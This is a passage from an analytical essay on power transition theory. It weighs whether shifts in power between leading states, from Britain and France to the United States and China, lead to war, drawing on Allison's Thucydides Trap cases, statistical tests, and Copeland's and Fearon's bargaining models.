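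So the reply is right if a hegemon is the state that sets the rules, since the United States went on setting the same rules for more countries. But it also implies that the United States was a global hegemon for more than forty years while a rival, armed with nuclear weapons from 1949, kept much of Europe and Asia outside the American order. By that standard, another state could become a global hegemon while the United States stayed powerful, heavily armed and outside the new order.

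The precedent is also limited because the Soviet Union, which lost, was the challenger. The case shows that a challenger can give up peacefully, but not that a leader would. The main measure on which the roles look different is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022), in *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China*, note that it ranked the Soviet Union ahead of the United States in 1975, which few people would now believe.

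If a hegemon must have no military rival of comparable strength, the Soviet collapse in 1991 contradicts the claim on both readings. The American and Chinese armies had fought in Korea, but that war ended 38 years earlier and did not bring down the Soviet Union. Under the other definitions 1991 is not an exception, because leadership did not change that year. American hegemony dates from the 1940s according to Gilpin and O'Brien, and also by the naval test, and the American economy was always larger than the Soviet one. For Wallerstein, the United States stopped being a hegemon in 1967, and the Soviet collapse did not make it one again.

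### China's overtaking of the United States on some measures

China has already passed the United States on several measures of power, and the two have not fought since Korea.

| Measure | Has China passed the United States? |
|---|---|
| CINC | Yes, in 1995 |
| Manufacturing output | Yes, around 2010 |
| GDP at purchasing-power parity | Yes, in 2016, or 2014 on earlier estimates |
| GDP at market exchange rates | No. The American economy is about 1.5 times as large |
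| GDP multiplied by GDP per head | No. The United States is well ahead |
| DiME index | Not by 2020. Most forecasts put it before 2060 |

The CINC date is hard to accept as a change of leadership because, as Moyer and his co-authors point out, the Chinese government was still adjusting its strategy to American dominance in 1995. They attribute the date to the weight CINC gives iron and steel, which modern armed forces depend on much less than those of 1914 did. Their own DiME index (diplomacy, military and economy) uses output, population, military spending, nuclear weapons and diplomatic ties. They projected it forward under 29 sets of assumptions, and China passed the United States before 2060 in 26 of them, most often in the early 2040s.

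Whether China or the United States has the larger GDP depends on the prices used. Purchasing-power parity adjusts for lower prices and wages in China. On this basis, an essay from CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, dates China's overtaking of the United States to 2016 and projects its share of world output in 2025 at 20 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the United States. At market exchange rates, it puts China's economy at about $20 trillion and the American economy at about $30 trillion. Modern Diplomacy's *Thucydides Trap* (2026) gives similar ratios for 2026 and treats the two economies as roughly equal. It also puts China's manufacturing capacity at about twice the American level.

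GDP at parity prices is the better measure for goods and labour that a government buys at home, including most of an army, while GDP at market rates is better for anything it has to buy abroad, such as oil or foreign technology.

Beckley's measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per head, gives a very different result. With the 2025 figures above, the American score is about nine times China's at market rates and more than twice China's at parity prices. The gap comes mostly from dividing by population, which is about 340 million in the United States and 1.4 billion in China.

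If the hegemon is the country with the largest economy at purchasing power parity, the United States had replaced China as hegemon by 1888, during the long gap between general wars, and China regained the position in about 2016. Neither change involved a general war or a war between the two countries, so either one is enough to make the claim false on both readings.

Few people who make the claim would accept that China has led the world for ten years. It does not set most international rules, its currency plays a small role in world finance, and it has no alliance system like the American one. On every other definition, these are power transitions without a hegemonic transition. They show that overtaking the leader in measured power doesn't immediately start a war, but ten years is short compared with the decades that earlier changes of leadership took.

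### The evidence from East Asia

Every case so far except China's comes from a system that European states built. In *Beyond Power Transitions*, Xinru Ma and Kang argue that theories of rising and declining powers reflect European history, and that no one who began with Asia would have thought of them. They studied 1,500 years of East Asian history and found that almost every regime change before the twentieth century began with internal rebellion or decay. China was far larger than Korea, Vietnam or Japan. Ma and Kang attribute the region's stability to a "common conjecture", a shared understanding of each country's rank and how it should behave. Korea, for example, expressed this understanding by sending regular tribute missions to the Chinese court. After a war or the fall of a dynasty, relations tended to return to the same pattern.

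Kang gave two examples to ChinaTalk. China and Vietnam negotiated a border in 1084 that is still in roughly the same place. In 1592 the Japanese ruler Hideyoshi sent an army through Korea to conquer China, with about 300,000 men and 700 ships by Kang's figures. Chinese troops helped drive the Japanese out and controlled Korea when the war ended in 1598, but they soon went home instead of annexing it.

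Kang calls this the only war between Japan, Korea and China from 1200 to 1800. That is true only if we exclude Mongol and Manchu armies. The Mongol rulers of China invaded Japan from Korea in 1274 and 1281, and the Manchus invaded Korea twice before they took Beijing in 1644. Chinese rebels had already captured the city and brought down the Ming dynasty, but the Manchus, a neighbouring people, then conquered the region's leading state in fighting that lasted for decades.

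Porter (2022), in *Thucydides Lives in Asia*, accepts that the region was often quiet but gives a different reason. He argues that China's neighbours didn't resist because they were within reach of its armies and had no ally strong enough to help them. Stronger, more distant states, such as the Timurid Empire in central Asia, did resist. He reads Hideyoshi's invasion as a response to a shift in power, since Japan had just been unified while China was short of money and busy with pirates and Mongol rebellions. Kang replies that there is almost no record of Hideyoshi comparing the two countries' strength. Peter Turchin, who studies the rise and fall of empires, offers a simpler explanation for China's restraint, that Korea, Vietnam and Japan were too far away for it to govern directly at a reasonable cost.

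Kang's own account makes it hard to tell whether culture or power explains the region's long peace. He told Chiusi (2024), in *Challenging Western Views*, that the smaller states "had no realistic chance of overtaking China". If so, the region had almost no power transitions, and its long peace cannot show that power transitions are safe. The ChinaTalk hosts objected that Japan did challenge China once it had industrialised and was able to. Kang conceded the point was fair, but he doubts that Japan ever matched China, which always had more people and resources. He thinks Japan was trying to survive in a world run by Western empires.

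Japan defeated China in 1894–95, took Taiwan and ended China's authority over Korea. China had been a regional hegemon under Gilpin's definition, because it set the rules and its neighbours mostly followed them. It lost that position in a war with the state that replaced it as the strongest in the region. This single regional case fits the strict reading of the claim better than either Britain's rise or America's.

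Ma and Kang have better evidence for their claim that leading states often fall from within. The Soviet collapse fits that pattern, and Chan also lists the Romans, the Habsburgs and the Ottomans. Internal collapse does not guarantee peace, however. Nobody invaded Russia in 1991, but the Manchus took advantage of the Ming collapse to conquer China.

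## What the case collections and statistical tests find

Only two new hegemons have emerged since 1688, too few to test whether shifts in power lead to war. Researchers therefore count rivalries in which one strong state was gaining on another and ask how often the two fought. This gives them more cases, but many are not contests for world leadership.

### Graham Allison's sixteen rivalries

The best-known collection is by Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. In a 2015 essay and the book *Destined for War* (2017), he reported that 12 of 16 rivalries between a rising and a ruling power over the past 500 years ended in war. He called the danger of war in such rivalries the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta.

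The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* states that the case file is meant to include every case since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. Allison's team started from general histories and from surveys by writers such as Gilpin and Levy, and followed *The New Cambridge Modern History* where accounts differed. The ruling power could lead in just one region or domain, such as the sea. A conflict had to kill at least 1,000 people a year to count as a war, so the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 counts as much as the Second World War.

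Eleven of the sixteen rivalries fall after 1688. The pairs and outcomes in the table below come from the Belfer Center's file, but the last two columns do not.

| Ruling power | Rising power | Outcome | Who attacked or declared war first | Did the rising power take over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Britain | Four wars, 1689–1763 | Each side, in different wars | Yes |
| Britain | France | War, 1792–1815 | France in 1793, Britain in 1803 | No |
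| Britain and France | Russia | Crimean War, 1853–56 | Britain and France | No |
| France | Germany | Franco-Prussian War, 1870–71 | France | Yes, on the continent |
| China and Russia | Japan | Wars of 1894–95 and 1904–05 | Japan | Yes, in East Asia |
| Britain | United States | No war | – | Yes |
| Britain, backed by France and Russia | Germany | First World War | Germany against Russia and France, then Britain against Germany | No |
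| Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | Second World War | Britain and France, after Germany invaded Poland. Germany attacked the Soviet Union in 1941 | No |
| United States | Japan | Second World War | Japan | No |
| United States | Soviet Union | No war | – | No |
| Britain and France | Germany since 1990 | No war | – | Yes, in political influence |

Eight of these eleven rivalries (73 per cent) ended in war, but the rising power lost five of those wars. It took over in five of the eleven rivalries, three times through war and twice without it. Only two of those takeovers, Britain's from France and America's from Britain, had much to do with world leadership. These cases are therefore better evidence about how rivals behave than about how new hegemons emerge.

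The four peaceful cases have little in common. The Belfer Center attributes the 1494 treaty between Portugal and Spain to their exhausting war in the 1470s, Spain's shortage of money and the pope's power to excommunicate either king. For the Cold War, it credits nuclear weapons, but also the distance between the United States and the Soviet Union, better reconnaissance and the arms agreements that began in 1972. In the German case, Margaret Thatcher had privately told President George H. W. Bush that she feared the Germans would gain peacefully what Hitler had failed to gain by war. After 1990, Germany became the strongest economy and political voice in western Europe without building armed forces to match.

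The fourth case is Britain and the United States. According to the file, Lord Salisbury, the prime minister who gave way over Venezuela, later regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could still have reduced American power to "manageable proportions". So at least one British leader had seen an advantage in stopping the United States earlier and concluded that it was too late.

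### Disputes over the cases

The rule leaves the team a lot of freedom because the file sets no threshold. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, asks whether a 20 per cent reduction in the gap between two economies would count if it took ten years, or if it took fifty. The file includes Germany's growing influence over its allies in the 1990s, but not the American takeover of France's position in Indochina after 1954.

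In *Is War with China Coming?*, the roundtable edited by Jackson, Rosemary Foot, a specialist on Asian security, suggests two more missing rivalries. One is Japan's economic challenge to the United States from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. In 1990, about 68 per cent of Americans thought it a greater threat than the Soviet military. The other involves the Soviet Union and then Russia, a dissatisfied power whose economy fell behind those of China, Germany and Japan. Lynch and Hoffman defend leaving Japan out because it relied on the United States for its security and competed with it only over trade. Their argument is reasonable, but much of it applies equally to Germany after 1990, which Allison includes.

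It is also unclear which power was rising. Jack Levy, reviewing a book by Steve Chan in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), writes that Allison mischaracterises the First World War as an Anglo-German struggle, when Germany feared Russia most. The case file partly supports this by describing Germany and Russia as a second Thucydides Trap. Germans expected the Russian army to outnumber theirs by three to one in 1917, and new railways had cut Russia's mobilisation time from six weeks to two. In that pairing, Germany is the established power and Russia the rising one. Allison's total number of wars doesn't change, but the case becomes an example of a state attacking because it feared decline.

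France in 1793 also fits the label "rising power" poorly. By the file's own figures, it had 76 ships of the line to Britain's 113, and its economy was backward by comparison. Its army, however, had grown. Russia's army before the Crimean War was larger than the British and French armies combined, but Russia lost. Neville Morley, a classicist who also wrote for Jackson's roundtable, points out that one can describe many past conflicts as a rising power confronting a ruling one, but that doing so does not show that the description is accurate.

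Hanania's most damaging objection is that the file includes only states that were already antagonists. It leaves out any country that grew quickly but that no one treated as a threat. China's rise, for example, would not be a Thucydides case if China had shown no interest in changing the balance of power in Asia. The file therefore cannot show how often a rise in power leads to war.

The Belfer Center says it looked for every case, not just a sample, so selection bias does not arise. That would be a good answer if the question were only how often threatening rivalries end in war, but it does not help with rises that nobody found threatening. The project has also listed fourteen more rivalries as candidates for a second phase, which is hard to reconcile with having found every case, although the second phase also accepts regional contests and lesser powers.

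Allison accepts that sixteen cases are too few to support a law. Hanania quotes his reply to that criticism, "Agreed," and his explanation that he never meant to create a data set for statisticians. On its *Destined for War* page, the Belfer Center likewise says that the aim is to prevent a future war, not to predict one. Yet Allison had written in *The Atlantic* that, "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not" between the United States and China, a prediction whose reliability depends on the sample behind it.

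The file has no comparison group either. Lynch and Hoffman cite Gary Goertz and Paul Diehl's finding that more than half of all wars since 1815 were between long-standing rivals. Rivals fight often, whether or not one is overtaking the other. Finding the effect of a shift in power would require comparing these sixteen rivalries with others in which the balance of power stayed steady.

Graduate students and faculty at New York University have set out to replicate the project. They object to using war as the outcome and would instead measure the quality of relations between the two states, because tension and economic conflict usually come before war. This would capture more of what happens during a shift in power, but it would address a different question, since relations between Britain and the United States were bad for much of the nineteenth century and the two did not fight after 1815.

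#### What Thucydides wrote

Allison's account starts from Thucydides' statement that the rise of Athens, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made war inevitable. In his review, *There is no Thucydides Trap* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2017), Arthur Waldron replies that the classicists Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian proved long ago that the Greek text contains no such trap. In *Straw Men and the Thucydides Trap* (2017), McKinney judges Waldron's review superficial, the same criticism Waldron had made of Allison's book.

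Morley takes a position between the two. He thinks that Thucydides offered something like Allison's idea, but wrote that the Spartans were "compelled" or "forced" to fight, not that war was inevitable. The rest of Thucydides' narrative gives a large role to allies, individual leaders' decisions and chance. Morley adds that this reading suits Allison better than the usual translation, since Allison also believes that leaders can escape the trap. Kagan's disagreement with Thucydides about the causes of one ancient war shows that the ancient case is disputed, like several of the modern ones, but does not prove that the trap is imaginary.

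Lesley Kennedy reports for the History website that the Chinese leader Xi Jinping has used the phrase "Thucydides Trap" with three American presidents. In Seattle in 2015, during Barack Obama's presidency, he said that there was no such thing as the trap, but that major powers could create one through repeated strategic miscalculation. He raised it with Joe Biden in 2024. When he met Donald Trump in Beijing in 2026, he asked whether China and the United States could "transcend" it and find a new model for relations between major powers. Pekingnology's *Xi Jinping on the Thucydides Trap* calls Beijing's engagement with Allison "damage control". Chan fears that leaders who expect a shift in power to be dangerous may act in ways that make it so. Xi's use of the phrase makes that worry more pressing, though it is not evidence for the theory.

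### Counting the cases again

The next table shows what happens to Allison's proportion under other rules. The two rows that include further candidates are Hanania's counts.

| Cases included | Wars | Cases | Share ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's full file | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| Full file without Germany since 1990 | 12 | 15 | 80% |
| Since 1688 | 8 | 11 | 73% |
| Since 1688, with the Second World War as one case and without Germany since 1990 | 7 | 9 | 78% |
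| Since 1688, only rivalries that the file describes as at least partly global | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| Since 1688, only rivalries in which the rising power took over | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| Full file plus the fourteen candidates | 19 | 30 | 63% |
| The same thirty, from the second half of the twentieth century onwards | 1 | 7 | 14% |

The five "global" rivalries are Britain against France up to 1763, Russia against Britain and France, the United States against Britain, Germany against Britain, and the Cold War.

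Removing doubtful cases changes the share of transitions that ended in war less than adding missing cases or changing the period does, and sometimes raises it. Lynch and Hoffman doubt that Germany since 1990 should count as peaceful, because American power still keeps order in Europe and the case is not over. Leaving it out raises the share from 75 to 80 per cent. If war and peace were equally likely, at least twelve wars in sixteen cases would occur only about 4 per cent of the time, but at least eight wars in the eleven cases since 1688 would occur about 11 per cent of the time. The record since 1688 therefore doesn't firmly establish that war is more likely than not.

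The last row matters most for any forecast, though it is one of the smallest. Either something changed around 1945 or seven cases went well by chance. Allison treats all five centuries alike, so his case file can't show which explanation is right.

### The National Defense University's count

Writing for the US National Defense University, Lynch and Hoffman concluded that three-quarters of great-power transitions since 1500 had involved a destructive war between great powers. Lynch (2024) repeats the figure in *The Future of Great Power Competition*. This figure looks like a second count that confirms Allison's.

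The three-quarters figure comes from Allison, who found that 12 of his 16 cases ended in war. Lynch and Hoffman support it with *Great Strategic Rivalries* (2016), a volume edited by the military historian James Lacey, in which only 2 of 15 rivalries passed without a direct clash between the two sides: the Cold War and Britain's accommodation of the United States. Lacey's proportion is higher, at 87 per cent, but his cases begin in the ancient world, and he chose them as great rivalries rather than as shifts in power. Many of the modern rivalries would appear in any such book, so the two lists can't be independent.

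The coding also uses a broad standard, counting a transition as a war case if it "culminated with" a great-power war or if such a war took place at any point during it. Lynch and Hoffman stress that transitions last for decades or centuries, which is long enough for a war to occur by chance.

They also study four rivalries in detail, and three ended in war:

- Britain and France, from the late eighteenth century
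- Britain and Germany
- the United States and Japan

Britain and the United States were the exception. Lynch and Hoffman say they chose the four cases as illustrations, because each resembled the present in some way, and left out the Cold War because so much had been written about it already. Had they included it, three of the five cases would have ended in war. The differences they found between the cases are more useful than this count. Britain and revolutionary France were in conflict over politics, ideology, information, trade and military power all at once, as were the United States and Japan by 1941. Britain and the United States still had military and diplomatic disputes around 1900 but agreed on much of the rest.

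### Statistical tests of power transition theory

Political scientists began testing the idea statistically long before Allison. They have usually tested Organski's theory that war becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger matches the dominant state's power.

Organski and Kugler's *The War Ledger* (1980) set the pattern for later studies. They measured power by gross national product between 1860 and 1975, divided those years into periods of about twenty years, and compared pairs of "contenders", the few states strong enough to compete for first place. This gave them twenty observations.

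| Balance between the two contenders | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
| One much stronger than the other | 0 | 4 |
| Roughly equal, with no overtaking | 0 | 6 |
| Roughly equal, with one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

War followed half of the overtakings and none of the other cases, which suggests that overtaking was necessary for war between contenders but not sufficient. The effect is very large, but the five observations of war come from only a handful of wars. Different pairs of opponents in the same world war count as separate observations, although the same crisis brought all of them in.

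The choice of wars and states also matters. Levy reports in the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues that Organski and Kugler included the Franco-Prussian War and the Russo-Japanese War along with the two world wars. He agrees with Chan that those two wars should have been left out, since none of the states in them wanted to challenge Britain or the global order. Foot cites Chan's earlier argument that the United States' economy had passed Britain's by the 1870s, but the theory does not treat the country as a central contender before 1914. If it had been one, Germany would have been overtaking the second-largest economy rather than the leader, and the First World War would no longer be an example of a challenger catching up with the dominant state.

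Later researchers tried to make the test broader:

- Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama (1988) used all the great powers instead of only the contenders, from 1816 to 1975, and replaced national product with a composite index. They too found that overtaking made war significantly more likely, which answered the complaint that Organski and Kugler had picked the right pairs.
- Woosang Kim (1992) went back to the years between 1648 and 1815, before industrial growth could explain why one state passed another. He added the support that each side could expect from its allies. War was more likely when the two sides were about equal on this basis and the challenger was dissatisfied. Overtaking through internal growth, the core of Organski's theory, mattered much less.
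- Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner (1996) applied the theory to regional rivalries in South America as well as to the great powers. They treated an unusually fast military build-up as a sign that a state wanted to change the existing order, and found that both rough equality and a build-up raised the risk of war.
- Indra de Soysa, John Oneal and Yong-Hee Park (1997) compared results from CINC, the index of six indicators, with results from Maddison's estimates of GDP. How well the theory did depended on which they used.

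Together, these tests support the modest claim that great powers of roughly equal strength fight more often than very unequal ones. The evidence that overtaking itself makes war more likely is weaker, since Kim's results link war to equality between coalitions rather than to one state's growth. The South American results are hard to interpret because a state that expects a war for any reason will build up its forces first.

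#### When the danger is supposed to come

The theory's supporters have changed their minds about timing. According to Levy, Organski expected in 1958 that the challenger would attack before it caught up. In 1980 Organski and Kugler found that it attacked afterwards. In 2000 Ronald Tammen and other supporters reported that the risk rises before the overtaking and falls after it. Most supporters now define rough equality as starting when the challenger reaches 80 per cent of the leader's power. A state that grows one percentage point a year faster than the leader takes about 22 years to go from 80 to 100 per cent, and it may stay within range for about as long after overtaking. The theory is hard to refute because it allows for war at any point in those 40-odd years.

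Levy thinks researchers have paid far too little attention to the simpler question of who starts these wars. The table of Allison's cases suggests no clear answer. The rising state struck first in both cases involving Japan and declared war in 1793. The ruling states declared war in 1854, 1870 and 1939, although in 1939 they were responding to a German invasion.

The theory's claim about dissatisfaction is harder to test. Organski held that satisfied states do not fight the leader, and his followers explain the peaceful American rise by saying that the United States was content with the British order. Levy finds this plausible, so he does not think the case contradicts the theory. But few of the statistical tests measure satisfaction. Researchers have tried to measure it by the similarity of two states' alliances or the interest rate at which a state can borrow, but each measure has met serious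 objections. Without a measure independent of the outcome, one can always say that the states that fought were dissatisfied and the others were not.

#### How the measure changes the answer

The effect of the measure is easiest to see in the best-known pairs since 1815.

| Overtaking | GDP | CINC | Naval strength | Did the two fight each other soon afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States passes Britain | Between 1850 and the early 1870s | By 1900 | 1941 | No |
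| Germany passes Britain | About 1908 | Before 1914 | Never | Yes, in 1914 |
| Soviet Union passes the United States | Never | By 1975 | Never | No |
| China passes the United States | About 2016 at purchasing-power parity, not yet at market prices | 1995 | Not yet | No |

The count is four overtakings and one war when power is measured by CINC, and three overtakings and one war when it is measured by GDP at purchasing-power parity. When it is measured by naval strength, the only overtaking was between two allies during a world war, so no case supports the theory.

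Critics dispute the one war in the table more than any other case. When Germany passed Britain in GDP and in CINC, the United States was already ahead of both. On either measure, then, no state that overtook the strongest power in this group has gone on to fight it. There are reasons to count 1914 as a challenge to the leading state, because Britain still led the world's navies and feared German industry. But doing so requires a different measure for each side, with Britain's leadership measured at sea and Germany's rise measured on land, where it was gaining.

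#### Tests that find no support

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reject nearly every part of power transition theory. They find that transitions are very rare, that most have been peaceful, and that transitions seldom result from differences in economic growth. Wars between rising and dominant powers are also infrequent, and neither side fights them mainly to defend or revise the international order.

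Their most important finding for the claim about hegemons is that wars have caused power transitions more often than the other way around. The American position in 1945 and Russia's in 1815 both fit this finding, which reverses the usual explanation that a rising state causes the war.

Lebow and Valentino also argue that the European and international systems have almost never had a hegemon in the full sense of a state able to order the system to suit itself, at the expense of the other major powers, for any length of time. Few transitions could meet this strict definition, which is close to Mearsheimer's. Their conclusion that growth rarely produces transitions is also hard to reconcile with the fact that the American economy overtook Britain's in peacetime. Their result about war is more robust, because readers can accept it even if they define a leader more loosely.

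For *The Past and Future of War*, Richard Ned Lebow built a data set of wars since 1648 and sorted them by motive. The fuller version, *Why Nations Fight* (2010), covers 94 wars and attributes 58 per cent of the motives to standing, meaning rank and honour, and only 18 per cent to security. Lebow concludes that the evidence gives no support to power transition theory. But coding motives takes a lot of judgement, and standing and power are hard to separate. A king who fights to be first in Europe may be acting just as the theory predicts a challenger will.

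### Studies that begin with decline

Most of the tests focus on the rising state. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland instead examines the state being overtaken, and argues that militarily dominant states start major wars when they expect a steep decline. His cases run from Sparta and Carthage through the wars of Louis XIV and Napoleon to the two world wars and the crises of the Cold War. The Belfer Center's file draws on his reading of 1521, in which Francis I of France attacked the Habsburgs to stop their rise. Copeland sees Germany in 1914 as the strongest military power in Europe, going to war before Russia could overtake it, whereas Allison lists Germany as the rising power.

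Apart from the Cold War crises, Copeland mostly selects cases that ended in war. This is a sensible way to learn how major wars begin, but it cannot show how often decline leads to one, because he mostly leaves out great powers that declined without a major war.

In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent identified 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the GDP ranking of great powers and stayed down for at least five years. In 11 to 15 of them, depending on how the hard-to-classify cases are counted, the declining power retrenched by cutting spending, reducing its commitments or relying more on allies. Six of the 15 possible retrenchers later regained their rank, and none of the states that refused to retrench did. Declining powers rarely chose preventive war.

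The comparison between the two groups probably makes retrenchment look more effective than it is, because states with fewer enemies can cut back more safely and would have had a better chance of recovering anyway. Most of the 18 declines were also small, such as a fall from third place to fourth. Only one involved the loss of first place, when the United States passed Britain around 1872. Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025) study the top position itself by tracking the British and American shares of world output as each declined, but two declines, one of them unfinished, are too few for a test.

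Copeland's findings are compatible with MacDonald and Parent's. Declining states may start most major wars even if most declining states never start one, just as most house fires may begin in kitchens although few kitchens burn down. To judge the danger of a particular shift in power, one needs the share of declining states that start major wars, which is much lower than Allison's 75 per cent.

MacDonald and Parent's list includes Britain twice, for 1872, when the United States passed it, and for 1908, when Germany did. Britain retrenched in the western hemisphere and settled its quarrels with the United States, but it went to war with Germany six years after Germany overtook it. The size of the shift can't explain the difference, since the United States went on to outgrow Britain by far more than Germany ever did.

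## Why a shift in power could lead to war

To explain why Britain fought Germany but not the United States, a theory has to show how a shift in power would lead a government to choose war. Scholars have proposed four main explanations, which differ on who attacks and why.

### The dissatisfied challenger and the outdated order

Organski's explanation focuses on the rising state. The leading state and its allies have arranged the international order to suit themselves. Other countries then industrialise, and the leader can do little to stop them because the growth happens inside their own borders. Some become powerful only after the leader has shared out the benefits, such as colonies and markets, and they resent their share. A dissatisfied state has little hope of winning a war while it is much weaker than the leader, but once it is nearly as strong, it can fight for a better position.

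The last step in the argument is the weakest. A challenger that has nearly caught up has a fair chance of winning, but if it is still growing, it will have a better chance later and could win more easily. Copeland therefore sees no logical reason for a state to attack while it is still rising, even if it wants status more than security.

In Gilpin's account, the international order consists of a ranking of states by prestige, a division of territory and a set of economic arrangements. These reflect the balance of power when the leading states settled them, usually after the last great war. States then gain power at different rates while the order stays much the same. According to P2P Foundation's *Power Transition School of Hegemonic Studies*, Gilpin's earlier work argues that a state tries to change the system only when it expects a net gain, and a growing state is more likely to expect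 one. The great powers gather into two blocs, each of which sees the other's gain as its own loss, and a minor crisis can then set off a hegemonic war.

Copeland groups Gilpin with Organski as a theorist who expects the rising state to attack. But in 1988 Gilpin wrote that his theory did not necessarily identify which side was responsible for a war. In his main example, Sparta, the declining leader, chose war because it believed time favoured Athens. He thought a third state often gained most, as Macedon did after Athens and Sparta had exhausted each other.

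Gilpin calls a mismatch between the distribution of power and the international order a necessary but not sufficient cause of hegemonic war. He does not explain why governments cannot revise the order without war, as Britain did in the Americas between 1895 and 1903.

### The declining state that strikes first

Copeland assumes that great powers want security and can never be sure what their rivals will want in future. In his account, when the state with the strongest armed forces expects to fall far behind and sees no way to prevent it, it fears that a stronger rival may later attack or coerce it. That fear can lead it to start a war while it still has the advantage, even without greed or ambition.

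In Copeland's theory, war is more likely when a state has the best army but its rival has the larger economy, or the people and land to build one, because the state's decline then looks both deep and inevitable. If there are several great powers, a declining state must be much stronger than each of the others to risk attacking, because they may join forces against it. If there are only two, it may attack when they are roughly equal, or sometimes even when it is the weaker one.

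*The Origins of Major War* argues that a declining state considers hard-line policies short of war as well as war itself. Its leaders must judge whether these policies would stop the decline, whether they might start a major war by accident, and how likely the rival is to attack later if it keeps growing.

Copeland writes that declining powers brought on all seven of the major wars before 1900 in his study.

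### Promises that a rising state cannot keep

Copeland explains why a declining state might prefer war to waiting, but a rising state could still try to prevent war by offering concessions. Because war destroys lives and property, it leaves the two sides with less to share, so in principle there is always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon asked what could stop two rational governments from reaching such a settlement in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

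One of his answers is a commitment problem. The rising state can promise to make only modest demands later, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise. Once it is stronger, it will do better by asking for more, and both sides know this in advance.

A declining state may attack even if it does not expect to be invaded. Fearon writes that it attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept". His example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, control of so much oil would have given it great influence over American policy, though it was never going to invade the United States. In Fearon's model, the two states may fight even though each understands the other perfectly, whereas Copeland's theory traces the declining state's fear to uncertainty about what its rival wants.

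The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept the rising state's larger demands, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no reason to fight now.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds the same mechanism in two other situations. In one, whoever strikes first gains a large advantage, so a state that negotiates gives that advantage to its opponent. In the other, the states are bargaining over a source of military power, such as high ground on a border.

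### A worked example

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows when a shift in power is dangerous. Two states divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If the declining state fights today, it has a 0.7 chance of winning both prizes, and the war costs it 0.1 whatever the result. Fighting now is therefore worth:

0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3

To keep the peace, the rising state can give up all of today's prize, but it cannot credibly promise more of tomorrow's than the declining state could then get by fighting. If the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.5, fighting tomorrow would be worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The rising state can then offer up to 1.4 in total, which is more than the 1.3 the declining state expects from attacking today, so the two states settle. If the chance falls to 0.3, fighting tomorrow would be worth only 0.2. The rising state can then offer at most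 1.2, so the declining state attacks today.

Now suppose that war costs 0.5. The declining state gets only 0.9 from fighting today, but it can get at least 1 from peace, even if it gets nothing tomorrow. Peace therefore holds, even though the shift in power is just as large.

| Chance of winning today | Chance tomorrow | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
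| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Peace |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | War |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.35 | Peace |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.45 | War |

Whether a declining state attacks depends on how far and how fast its chance of winning a war falls, and on how destructive the war would be. Being overtaken makes no difference by itself. A state whose chance slips from 0.55 to 0.45 loses its lead but still prefers peace, while one whose chance drops from 0.9 to 0.55 attacks, even though it would still be the stronger side after the decline.

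The cost has to be high to prevent war, though. When the chance falls from 0.7 to 0.3, peace holds only once the cost reaches 0.4. Raising the cost from 0.1 to 0.3 is not enough, because it makes fighting tomorrow less attractive by the same amount as fighting today.

The example also depends on the rising state, once it is stronger, keeping everything the two states save by not fighting tomorrow. Suppose the declining state gets this saving instead, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. When the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.3, its rival has a 0.7 chance and would settle for 0.6 tomorrow, leaving 0.4 for the declining state. The declining state could then get a total of 1.4 from peace, so the war would not happen.

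Powell's version gives the declining state this better deal and runs for an unlimited number of periods. Let d be the share of the prize that a war would destroy. If both states care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than:

d ÷ (1 − d)

If a war would destroy 10 per cent of the prize, a fall of more than about 11 percentage points leads to war. If it would destroy 25 per cent, the fall has to be more than 33 points, and if it would destroy half, no fall is large enough. This is one reason nuclear weapons might make shifts in power safer. The rule applies to each period separately, so the speed of the fall matters too. If war would destroy 10 per cent of the prize, a fall of 40 points leads to war when it happens in one period, but not when it is spread evenly over four.

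Economic growth seldom changes the balance of power that quickly. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". Military changes can shift the balance faster, as Russia's new railways did before 1914.

### The four explanations and 1914

| Explanation | Who should start the war | Who that would be in 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Organski | A dissatisfied state that has nearly caught up with the leader | Germany, against Britain |
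| Gilpin | Either side | Any of the great powers |
| Copeland | The strongest military power, when it expects to decline | Germany, against Russia |
| Fearon and Powell | A state about to lose a lot of bargaining power | Germany and Austria-Hungary, against Russia |

Germany could be the attacker in every row, so its choice of enemy is more informative. Its chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Britain to stay out, which would be strange if Germany was fighting Britain for leadership. Fearon describes how Bethmann Hollweg avoided asking London directly what it would do and pretended to go along with a British proposal for a peace conference.

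Copeland's theory fits 1914 better. He cites estimates by Jacek Kugler and William Domke that Germany was then almost as powerful as Britain, Russia and France combined. But Russia had far more people and land, so the theory would predict German leaders' fear of its growing army.

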